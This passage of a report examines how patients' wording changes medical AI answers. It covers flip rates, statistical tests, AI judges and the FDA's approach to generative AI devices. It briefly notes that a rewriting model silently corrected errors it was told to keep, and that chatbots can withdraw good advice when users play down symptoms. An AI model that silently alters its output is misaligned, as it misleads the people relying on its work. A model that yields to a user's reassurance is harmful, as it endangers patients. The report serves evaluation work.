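| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 63.1% |

Clinicians' shorthand caused the largest loss, so a detector that works on patients' wording may still fail in a hospital. The figures also somewhat understate the loss, because the researchers used whichever layer of the model worked best on the test itself for each wording. When they chose the layer using only textbook wording, as a developer with no other wordings would have to, the average loss grew from 9.5 to 16.0 points.

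Training the detectors on all four wordings recovered about 6 points on the three non-textbook ones and lowered scores on textbook wording by at most about 3 points. On 84 real patients' questions from MedRedQA, the textbook-trained detectors scored 69.5% and 68.0% for the two larger models but only 60.6% and 54.2% for the smaller ones. Scores fell more when the exam changed than when the wording did, averaging 56% on questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

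In use, a detector also needs a cutoff score below which it flags an answer. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the wording of the question. A cutoff chosen for textbook questions could therefore miss most errors, or flag far too many correct answers, when questions are worded differently.

### What the remedies add to the test

Every remedy gives the tester something new to check:

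| Remedy | Additional test |
|---|---|
| New instructions | All wordings again after each edit, with accuracy reported for each group |
| Form or rewriting | A comparison of the intermediate text with the patient's message, for lost and invented facts |
| Clarifying questions | Whole conversations, including how often people stop answering and how often an answer makes the result worse |
| Training on paraphrases | Wordings from a source that played no part in training, and cases from another hospital |
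| Switching off a feature | Accuracy and use of the image, repeated whenever the model changes |
| Error detector | Missed errors and false alarms in each register, at the cutoff the product will use |

Running the model more often usually takes less effort than checking what a rewriting step produces. With 500 cases in four wordings, the step produces 2,000 texts. If a clinician needs three minutes to compare each one with the original, checking them all takes 100 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 15 hours. If the clinician found no invented doses in that sample, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 messages a day for a service that handles 10,000 a day.

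## How should sensitivity to wording be measured?

A system can be equally accurate with two wordings and still answer many cases differently. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 cases right with wording A and 900 right with wording B. Each wording produces 100 errors, but the accuracies don't show whether the errors occur in the same 100 cases.

| Where the errors fall | Right only with A | Right only with B | Cases where correctness differs |
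|---|---|---|---|
| In the same cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independently of each other | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| In entirely different cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The accuracy gap is zero in every row. Real systems probably fall between the first two rows, because a case that is hard in one wording tends to be hard in another. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which covers two diagnostic tests given to the same patients, also uses the independent figure as the upper limit.

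Faghih and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3 1.7B on 385 general-knowledge questions. According to their percentages, it got 65 right in the original wording and also 65 when they took its most common result across all wordings. But 22 questions went from right to not right, and another 22 went the other way.

Their mismatch rate for this model is 23.1%, or 89 questions, because it also counts 45 changes between a wrong answer and no answer. Those changes matter in medicine, since no answer is usually safer than a wrong one. Testers therefore need to state what counts as a change. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of the answers to their X-ray questions because software could not classify them as yes or no. Some of these were hedges like "cannot determine", so a change from "yes" to that answer did not count as a flip.

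A flip rate also depends on whether it counts pairs of wordings or whole questions. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a model for chest X-rays was right 78.7% of the time but flipped on 74% of its predictions. If 74% were the rate for a single rewording of yes/no questions, the model could get at most 47% of the reworded questions right. More likely, a question counted as flipped if any of its rewordings changed the answer. That rate grows with the number of rewordings, as the calculation for the exam questions showed. The share of pairs that flip is easier to compare between studies because it doesn't grow this way.

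### The worst of several wordings

A claim that a system works however people word their questions calls for a stricter score, the share of cases that it gets right in every wording tested. Suppose it is 95% accurate with each of five wordings. If all the errors fall in the same cases, it gets 95% of cases right every time. If no two wordings share an error, the five sets of errors add up, which leaves

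1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%.

If the errors are independent, the share is 0.95⁵ = 77%. The average accuracy is 95% in all three situations.

On the same set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% correctly in the original wording, 58.5% correctly in every wording, and 85.7% correctly in at least one. For a person asking one question, the chance of a right answer is close to the average accuracy across wordings, which was 73.7%, not 58.5%.

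The all-wordings score can also fall when wording has no effect. A system with an independent 95% chance of answering correctly on every run would get only 77% of cases right in all five repeats of a single wording. The score therefore needs a baseline that repeats a single wording as many times as there are wordings in the test. Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling, but a hosted model like GPT-4.1 may still vary between runs, which could account for part of the drop.

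Testers can also report accuracy for the register where the system scores lowest, which matters to people who always write in one register, such as a dialect. But the lowest of several scores tends to be low partly by chance. If a system's true accuracy is 95% in each of five registers, and each is tested on a separate set of 400 cases, the lowest score will be about 1.3 points below 95% on average.

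### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a clinical AI agent changes its decisions when its input stays the same. The agent handled 16 invented cases in several steps, from triage to prescribing. The researchers ran each case ten times and compared every pair of runs on six yes/no decisions. On average, the decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was lowest for transfer to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about a controlled drug (17.9%), for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

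They wanted this baseline for experiments that change a patient's race or insurance, but the arithmetic is the same for wording. Suppose a system recommends emergency care with probability *p* for wording A and *q* for wording B. The chance that one answer to A differs from one answer to B is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The two terms in the brackets are the chances that two runs of A differ and that two runs of B differ. Wording adds only the square of its effect on the probability of a recommendation. If the probability of recommending emergency care drops from 90% with A to 80% with B, repeats of A differ 18% of the time and repeats of B differ 32% of the time, for an average of 25%. A and B differ from each other 26% of the time. One patient in ten loses the right advice, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the 25% baseline. A tester who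 repeated only wording B would find fewer flips between the wordings (26%) than between repeats (32%).

This changes how to interpret the framing study described earlier, where opposite framing lowered agreement by 4.2 points. If the repeated questions covered both framings equally, framing could have completely reversed the answer on about 4% of questions, or shifted the probability of an answer by about 20 percentage points on every question. The flip rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but repeated runs of each question in both framings could.

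A test of direction is better than a comparison with repeats at detecting a small effect that mostly goes one way. One such test, McNemar's, uses only the cases where exactly one wording gets the right answer. If wording has no effect, each of these cases is equally likely to favour either wording. Suppose that switching to a patient's wording changes 30 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 450 tests. If 20 answers changed in each direction, the test would not detect an effect, even if wording caused all 40 changes. Testers therefore need both methods.

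The repeats should use the settings of the finished product. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped varying between repeats, but a hosted model still changed its decision in 22 of 960 comparisons. Testing at zero can also exaggerate the effect of wording if the product runs at a higher temperature. At zero, a rewording that lowers the probability of an answer from 51% to 49% would flip the answer every time.

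In one study, taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the run-to-run variation in the main model, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 18% to 64%. Results from a test that uses such a vote apply only to products that also use one.

In a four-case pilot of the same study, the baseline was wrong because inputs that were meant to be identical differed. The model had first declined to answer at the prescribing step, and a second request for the reference version included extra wording to explain that the cases were invented. Repeating the supposedly identical inputs appeared to change 5 of 24 decisions, while the largest demographic comparison changed 6. To avoid this problem, testers should keep the exact text of every request. They should also run the wordings in random order, so that an unannounced update to the model doesn't affect only one of them.

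### Counting harmful flips

Harmful changes in an answer should be counted separately, because some could kill a patient while others are harmless. Suppose rewording changes the answer in 40 of 1,000 cases. In 12 of them, the system names a different diagnosis with the same treatment. In 18 it recommends more urgent care, and in 10 less urgent care. Doctors who don't know which wording led to which answer judge that 4 of those 10 changes would endanger the patient. The flip rate is 4%, and the rate of harmful flips is 0.4%. A second system with a flip rate of 2% could be more dangerous if 15 of its 20 flips were harmful.

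Evaluators should count harmful flips separately because improvements in other cases can't make up for them. Doctors should also review how answers change when the same wording is repeated. If just as many of those changes are harmful, changing how the system handles wording won't solve the problem. The count of flips misses cases where both wordings get dangerous advice, so evaluators must report accuracy alongside it.

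### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a tester tries 100 cases in two wordings, and the second wording loses seven right answers and gains three. The difference is not significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.34). But the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 10, so 100 cases are too few to rule out a serious loss. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes reading such a result as proof of no difference as a fundamental misinterpretation. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the absence of an effect but never for it. If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as proof, a manufacturer could get that result by testing very few cases.

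An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, which is to run two one-sided tests. For a margin of 3 points, one test must rule out a loss of 3 points or more, and the other must rule out a gain of 3 points or more. One can also use a confidence interval. If each test has a 5% error rate, the whole 90% interval must lie inside the margin (*Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps*).

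A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass. For example, if a model loses 535 right answers and gains 465 across 10,000 cases, its accuracy falls by 0.7 points (p = 0.03), but the 90% interval of 0.2 to 1.2 points is well inside a 3-point margin. Xia's study of hospital cases compared how similar answers were between registers with how similar they were between repeats. For the polite, anxious and dialect registers, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero but stayed inside the margin of ±0.05, so those registers probably had a real but very small effect on this measure.

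How much the result means depends on the margin, which Lakens advises basing on the smallest effect that would matter. Xia set the margin at ±0.05 because that was about three times the width of the confidence interval for the average similarity between repeats (0.632 to 0.647). But that width mostly reflects the number of cases. With four times as many cases, the interval would be about half as wide and the same rule would give a margin of about ±0.025, although nothing would have changed for patients. The interval also seems to come from the study's own runs, so it is unclear how Xia could have used it to set a margin that was fixed in advance.

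A margin for accuracy is easier to interpret. A loss of 3 percentage points means 300 more wrong answers per 10,000 patients. For a system that is 98% accurate, that would raise errors from 200 to 500, so even a small margin can allow a large relative increase in errors.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on *d*, the share of discordant cases, which are those where only one wording gets the right answer. If the two accuracies are equal, the standard error of the accuracy gap is √(d / n) for *n* cases. Enough cases must be tested for the interval to fit inside the margin *m* despite chance variation in the gap:

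n = (z(1−α) + z(1−β/2))² × d / m².

Here α is the error rate of each one-sided test and 1 − β is the power, the chance of passing if there really is no difference. The term z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *x*. With an α of 5% and 90% power, both z values are 1.645. For 10% discordance and a margin of 3 points, this gives

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 1,200.

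The table shows how the number changes:

| Share of discordant cases | Margin 3 points | Margin 2 points | Margin 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 1,350 | 5,400 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 2,700 | 10,800 |
| 18% | 2,200 | 4,900 | 19,500 |

With 400 cases and 10% discordance, a system with identical accuracy on both wordings would pass the 3-point test only about 20% of the time. Very accurate systems need fewer cases, because a system that is 98% accurate on each wording can give discordant results in at most 4% of cases. That may be why only the two least accurate of Xia's five main models had intervals extending past the accuracy margin.

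The formula assumes no true difference in accuracy between wordings. If the patient's wording lowers accuracy by 1 point, which would be acceptable under a 3-point margin, the test needs about 2,100 cases instead of 1,200 to keep 90% power. A manufacturer who claims equivalence for five registers must pass five tests. If these were independent, each with 90% power, the chance of passing all five would be 59%.

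The sample size *n* is the number of cases, so Xia correctly based the intervals on the 400 cases rather than on the number of calls to the models. Repeats and extra paraphrases make each case's result more precise, but they don't show how the system handles other illnesses.

### When a test finds no harmful flips

An accuracy margin of 3 points is far too loose for harmful flips, since it would allow 30 per 1,000 cases. For rare events, testers can calculate the highest rate consistent with the data. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no harmful flips in *n* independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, the rule of three used earlier for faulty rewordings. If 3,000 cases produce no harmful flips, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000.

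*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule for side effects of medicines and adds that it applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 cases were in dialect, the limit for people who write in dialect is 1 in 100. Testing 600 cases in five wordings each doesn't give 3,000 independent cases, because a system that handles one wording of a case safely will often handle the others safely.

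*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If reviewers notice only 80% of harmful flips, finding none in 3,000 cases is equivalent to perfect reviewers finding none in 2,400, and the upper limit on the true rate rises to 1 in 800. If reviewers do find harmful flips, the limit is higher than the observed rate. For instance, the four found in 1,000 cases in the example above are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 in 1,000.

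### A keyword count that found a loss

The way testers compare answers can itself create an apparent effect of wording. Xia used a common method to check whether a model's answer retains the facts listed for each case: splitting the facts into keywords and counting how many appear in the answer. By this measure, the five main models retained 37.1% of the facts when the Chinese text was neutral and 30.3% when it imitated a poorly educated patient, a loss of 6.85 points (95% confidence interval 6.18 to 7.50). The loss ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-6.2 Sol to 10.9 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

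Almost all of the loss came from one kind of fact:

| Kind of fact | Neutral | Poorly educated |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptom | 40.4% | 10.7% |
| Associated symptoms | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| Trigger | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Important negative findings | 30.1% | 25.8% |
| Time of onset | 23.1% | 18.0% |

Xia's explanation is that the models used the patient's own words. The list might contain "retrosternal crushing pain", while the patient and then the model wrote "a heavy pressure in the chest", so the keyword count would miss a fact that the model had kept. Two other results support this explanation. The number of facts retained was unrelated to the length of the input. The version for a patient who knows a lot about health showed no loss, even though it was also reworded and was about 41% longer than the neutral one, presumably because its precise medical terms were close to those on the list.

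This is a convincing explanation for the main symptom. It is less certain for negative findings and time of onset, where about a seventh and a fifth of the matches disappeared, respectively. Different words for the same fact may explain those losses too, but some facts could have been missing from the answers. The measure also suited the task poorly. The models had to give a diagnosis, next steps and warning signs, not repeat the history, so their answers matched barely more than a third of the facts even with neutral wording.

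A measure that favours textbook terms will show a loss whenever answers use everyday ones, and a larger sample makes that false result more statistically significant instead of correcting it.

#### "Semantic similarity" also counts words

Xia rejects the keyword result partly because a second measure, called semantic similarity, showed almost no change. That measure is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The items are pairs of neighbouring characters in Chinese and words of at least three letters in English, so this measure doesn't compare meanings either.

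Two short pairs of English answers show the problem:

| First answer | Second answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Stable angina. See a cardiologist this week. | Stable angina. See a cardiologist this month. | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Call an ambulance immediately. | Phone emergency services now. | 0/7 = 0 |

The two answers in the first pair differ in urgency but score above 0.64, Xia's average for repeats of the same input. The two answers in the second pair give the same advice as each other but score zero.

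In longer answers, an important change can have little effect on the similarity score. Suppose two Chinese answers each contain 500 different character pairs and have a similarity of 0.64. About 19 of the shared pairs could change before the similarity dropped by 0.05. Changing that many pairs is enough to replace "go to hospital immediately" with "see a doctor next week". In Xia's results, the models' terms for the main symptom changed enough with the poorly educated wording to remove about three-quarters of the keyword matches, yet similarity fell by only 0.007.

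The similarity result therefore doesn't show whether the keyword loss was real. The stable accuracy of the diagnoses is better evidence that the models understood the main symptom, though it doesn't show that the rest of the advice stayed the same. The accuracy score also relies on matching text. In English, an answer counted as correct if at least 60% of the words overlapped, and in Chinese if one string contained the other. In Chinese, as in English, the term for unstable angina contains the term for stable angina, so the Chinese rule could accept an emergency diagnosis in place of a less urgent one. It is unknown whether this happened in the study.

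Xia recommends having people or an entailment model judge whether the meaning is the same. To check for lost facts, clinicians could read a random sample of answers and mark whether each fact is present, however it is worded. They could separately record how urgent the advice is.

### AI judges

Reading thousands of answers takes clinicians a long time, so many studies use a second AI model as the judge. Garcia and colleagues at the FDA state that researchers must first show that the judge reproduces human assessments well enough, because its errors carry over into the result. They list known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position, and the judge's own output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that judges often confuse how an answer is presented with how good it is.

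This is a particular problem in tests of wording, because models tend to answer plain questions in plain language. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in both registers. The judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers in medical language and 8% of correct answers in everyday language, and rejects all wrong answers. It will report accuracies of

0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% and 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%,

a gap of 5.4 points that doesn't exist. A judge that prefers plain language could just as easily hide a real gap.

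AI judges' verdicts also depend on how their instructions are worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 AI judges 880 items, most of them not medical, each with two equivalent instructions, such as to check whether a statement was factually correct or whether it was accurate. They also repeated the same instruction to measure run-to-run variation. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points more than repetition did when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. For yes/no verdicts on factual accuracy, the difference was 6 points. This suggests asking a medical judge narrow questions, such as whether the answer tells the patient to seek care today, rather than for an overall rating.

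An inconsistent judge can appear less sensitive to wording than it is. On the coherence task, DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 67.0% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 61.6% when it was reworded, a difference of 5 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99.2% and 77.2%, a difference of 22 points, although it was more consistent in both conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret this difference for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time when the instruction is repeated.

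High agreement between two judges can also be misleading. Mishra and colleagues used judges from different model families to check their reworded medical answers. The judges agreed on at least 92% of the yes/no questions, but agreement beyond chance was only fair to moderate. If two judges each approve 95% of items at random, they will agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of them. Actual agreement of 94% would then be only (94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5) = 37% of the possible improvement over chance. This figure is called Cohen's kappa.

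To find out whether a judge reacts to style, testers can take answers that clinicians have marked as right or wrong, rewrite them in several registers, and see whether the judge's verdicts change. The wrong answers need to stay wrong when rewritten, but Mishra and colleagues found that the rewriting model silently corrected medical errors unless its instructions included an example of a wrong answer that stayed wrong.

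The judge's agreement with clinicians has to be measured separately in each register, because a good average can hide the bias in the calculation above. This takes many answers. If the judge is wrong about 5% of the time and clinicians check 200 separate answers in each of two registers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the judge's error rates extends about 4 points either side, which is wider than a 3-point margin. For open-ended questions, such as whether a reply to a patient is complete, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether a judge can match skilled clinical judgement.

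Clinicians can save time by concentrating on the cases where the judge reports a change. If that is 10% of 1,200 cases, they read about 240 answers instead of 2,400. They also need to read a random sample of the other pairs, because those will include any changes the judge missed, such as one from "today" to "next week".

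## What do regulators ask for?

No medical device law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically requires manufacturers to test an AI on paraphrases or on patients' own language. The law in all three places does require a device to work for its intended users, and manufacturers of an app that people type into would find this hard to show without testing it on the ways people type. FDA came close to an explicit requirement in August 2026, when it listed paraphrases, dialects and literacy levels among the things manufacturers might test, but it did so in a discussion paper that requires nothing.

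| Document | Status | What bears most on wording |
|---|---|---|
| US quality system rules | Binding | Manufacturers must validate a device for its intended use |
| FDA's human factors guidance | Recommendation | Tests with representative users |
| FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (2025) | Draft | Repeatability and results for subgroups |
| FDA's discussion paper (2026) | Request for comments | Paraphrases, dialects, accents and literacy |
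| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Foreseeable variation in how laypeople use a device |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Robustness to errors and inconsistencies |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | Design for the knowledge and education of users |
| UK National Commission report (2026) | Advice | Staged authorisation and continuing monitoring |

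### Existing rules and guidance in the United States

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in its intended use, technology and performance. This comparison may not cover how users word their questions, because the older device may have accepted only numbers from a keypad.

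Manufacturers must also follow FDA's quality system rules, which until February 2026 required them to validate a device against users' needs under actual or simulated conditions of use. The rule that replaced these provisions incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which also requires validation for the intended use. For an app that advises adults at home about chest pain, a test using only textbook vignettes would arguably not meet this requirement. But the manufacturer chooses the test inputs, and the rule doesn't mention phrasing.

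FDA's guidance on human factors (how people use a device and what mistakes they make) recommends testing with representative users and suggests at least 15 from each distinct user group. If the participants type their own messages, the test will include some natural wording, but 15 people are too few to find uncommon failures. Even if none of the 15 has a problem, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

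These tests also focus mainly on use errors, such as a patient misreading an instruction. If a patient describes a symptom clearly and the model misinterprets it, the patient has made no error. The manufacturer would need to check how the model interpreted the participant's words as well as whether the participant completed the task.

In January 2025, FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance for AI devices in general, marked "Not for Implementation". The draft refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies and to separate results for subgroups, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. A repeatability study could measure run-to-run variation, and a subgroup analysis could compare speakers of different dialects if the manufacturer recorded dialect. Neither would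 show whether a device gives the same answer when the same case is worded differently.

FDA has been slow to finalise the draft guidance. It put the draft on its B-list of guidance to finalise, which has lower priority than the A-list. In spring 2026, Michelle Tarver, director of FDA's device centre, said the centre still intended to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. Even the final version would only make recommendations, and manufacturers could meet the law in other ways.

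### Has FDA authorised a device with a language model?

Published accounts disagree about whether FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The company behind the app describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. But in September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

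FDA's records show that patients can speak or type to an "UpDoc Agent" to report their blood sugar, meals, missed doses and symptoms. The software then uses fixed rules to calculate the insulin dose, within a plan the patient's clinician has set. The clearance letter, its attached summary and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* do not mention AI or a language model.

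The evidence that the device uses a language model comes from outside FDA. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA submissions, cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google models. In June 2026, Innolitics could not tell whether UpDoc's announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one, but it later treated K253281 as the clearance of a language-model function.

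The FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device that converses with patients, probably with the help of a language model. The agency's public records don't show that it authorised UpDoc as a generative AI device. They also don't show that it has cleared any device in which a language model chooses the diagnosis or the dose.

FDA's definition may explain the disagreement. A device counts as generative AI-enabled if the generative model is "integral" to its output or functionality, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA could regard UpDoc's conversation as a way of entering data for a dose calculator rather than as integral to the device. One could also argue that it is integral because it supplies the facts for the calculation.

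Another possible explanation is the way FDA compiles its public list of AI devices. FDA says it mainly looks for AI-related terms in the devices' summaries, which could miss a device like UpDoc, whose summary contains none. It is unclear whether the spokesperson relied on that list.

#### What FDA's records show about UpDoc and wording

Fixed dosing rules limit the harm that wording can do, but they don't eliminate it. A patient might say "I did my shot last night but not the night before". If the software records both doses as taken, it can calculate the wrong dose even if it applies every rule correctly.

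UpDoc has an extra safeguard for symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that isn't in the treatment plan, UpDoc locks and tells them to seek medical attention. This protects someone who describes a symptom in unfamiliar words, such as "I've been all wobbly", only if the software recognises it as a symptom rather than small talk.

The company's summary, attached to the clearance letter, lists voice and chat entry among the main differences between UpDoc and the older dose calculator used for comparison. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and human factors tests, but no clinical tests. The patients in the human factors study differed in their experience with technology and their ability to manage diabetes. The FDA concluded that users could operate the device safely.

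The summaries don't mention tests of paraphrases, accents or dialects. This is only weak evidence that the company ran none, because FDA's public summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer may submit. But the omission means other manufacturers can't learn from the clearance how much testing of wording FDA considers enough.

The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make specified changes without a new submission if they pass agreed tests. The company may add Spanish or Mandarin to the app and its patient instructions, enable more ways of entering data, and change how the system defines symptoms. FDA's summary mentions software tests that must all pass, and human factors evaluations when the risk warrants them. According to the summary, data imported from other sources must also match manually entered values exactly. The summary doesn't describe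 a similar rule for conversation, which would require the software to record the same facts when they are worded differently.

#### Products that reach patients without authorisation

Some generative AI is already in use without FDA authorisation. FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health.

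The pilot could produce valuable evidence on wording, since callers describe their problems in their own words and accents. Whether it does depends on what the companies record and analyse. A product's entry into the pilot is not evidence that it handles these differences well.

MedTech Dive also reports that the FDA does not currently oversee general-purpose chatbots. Many of the patient messages described earlier went to such chatbots, so even a strict rule for medical devices would not have covered them.

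### FDA's 2026 discussion paper

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee raised part of the problem before the agency published its paper. The committee recommended that manufacturers measure repeatability, reproducibility and error rates before a generative AI device reaches the market, and include stress-test results, according to FDA. In an earlier paper prepared for the committee, FDA had cautioned that existing quantitative tests may not be enough to ensure the safe use of generative AI, according to a summary by the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

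On 18 August 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until 19 October. FDA states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The document also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

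Formal FDA policy on generative AI devices could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices generally in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, its decisions on individual devices set precedents.

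#### Two axes of risk

FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative AI function by what the function does and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first factor ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of FDA's examples of how risk varies. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. When software acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

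FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the answer less directive. Functions for patients may count as riskier than the same functions for clinicians because patients are less able to check the output.

A patient's wording can affect where an answer falls on the first axis. If the man with chest pressure asks what can cause such a feeling, a list of causes is general information, but if he asks whether he can wait until Monday, a direct answer tells him what to do. Because a chat that begins with information can end in advice to act, FDA considers how a conversation could realistically develop. A manufacturer that classified its app from the opening message alone could underestimate the risk.

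A manufacturer can't yet use the axes to work out how much evidence it needs. According to Covington, FDA hasn't assigned a level of testing to each region of the chart or linked the regions to its existing device classes. The chart also doesn't determine whether a product is a medical device.

#### Tests of the finished device

The FDA proposes testing the product that users will receive, including its instructions, search tools, safeguards and screen, rather than the language model alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that benchmark scores for the model are unlikely to be enough. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which a single line of instructions or the use of a compressed copy of the model changed the answers.

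The paper compares the evaluation of a device to that of a doctor, who qualifies without being tested on every possible case. First comes benchmarking, which means running many tests without involving patients. Manufacturers would choose from ten elements according to the intended use and risk. Five of these bear on wording, as Innolitics' account of the paper's appendix shows:

| Element | Examples of what FDA might want tested |
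|---|---|
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of the input, long conversations |
| Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Recognition of emergencies | Time taken to advise urgent care, resistance to false reassurance, too much or too little urgency |
| Information gathering | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
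| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, excessive trust in the software |

The first element covers both paraphrases and repeated runs, so one test could compare how much the answers change when a question is reworded with how much they change when the same wording is repeated. Input order matters because one patient may begin with the pain and another with a long account of the week before it. Like the simulated WhatsApp conversations, tests of long conversations could show whether a chatbot withdraws good advice when the user plays down the symptoms.

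The second element covers accent, dialect and literacy. Accent affects devices that accept speech, because the software can transcribe a word incorrectly before any language model processes it. Dialect and literacy affect both speech and text. A manufacturer could test a hundred paraphrases in standard English and learn almost nothing about how these differences affect its device.

FDA counts excessive urgency as a failure too, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

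The paper sets no requirements, so it gives no minimum number of paraphrases, maximum flip rate or equivalence margin. Under its principles for the tests, manufacturers would fix their methods and passing scores in advance, and the people who grade the answers would be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. FDA would expect the same independence if the grader were a language model. An independent language model could still grade inaccurately, and it could give higher scores to answers in medical language.

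The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks can enter a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real use. It asks whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets. A secret set of paraphrases would be harder to train a model on, but its value would still depend on whether the paraphrases resemble what patients write.

#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

After benchmarking, FDA would want some confirmation that the device works in real or realistic clinical use. Innolitics lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

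| Approach | What happens | What it can show about wording |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers past patients' messages or records | How it handles real wording, but not how those patients would have replied |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs alongside normal care and nobody uses its output | How it handles current wording, but not how people respond to its questions |
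| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Whether different ways of telling the same case change the conversation |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Whether its answers are right for the messages it received |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow the device in planned use, sometimes in a randomised trial | Whether people who express themselves differently get and follow good advice |

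The last column is an interpretation, not FDA's text. FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. Manufacturers could add synthetic data to a retrospective evaluation where real data are scarce, and FDA asks how they should account for the differences between synthetic and real data. The simulated patients described earlier, for example, cooperate too readily and write too uniformly.

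For open-ended answers, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician. The comparison would be fair only if the device and the clinicians received the same wording. If the device received "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" while the clinicians received a tidy summary that mentioned diabetes, the clinicians could do better because they had better information, not better judgement.

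Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA may sometimes want to test the device and its user together. Such tests would detect failures like those in the UK experiment, where people using a chatbot identified far fewer conditions than the model did alone. FDA does not specify how many people these studies should include or which outcomes they should measure.

#### Monitoring after release

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It describes three options:

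- The manufacturer repeats the benchmark tests on a schedule, and whenever the underlying model or another important component changes.
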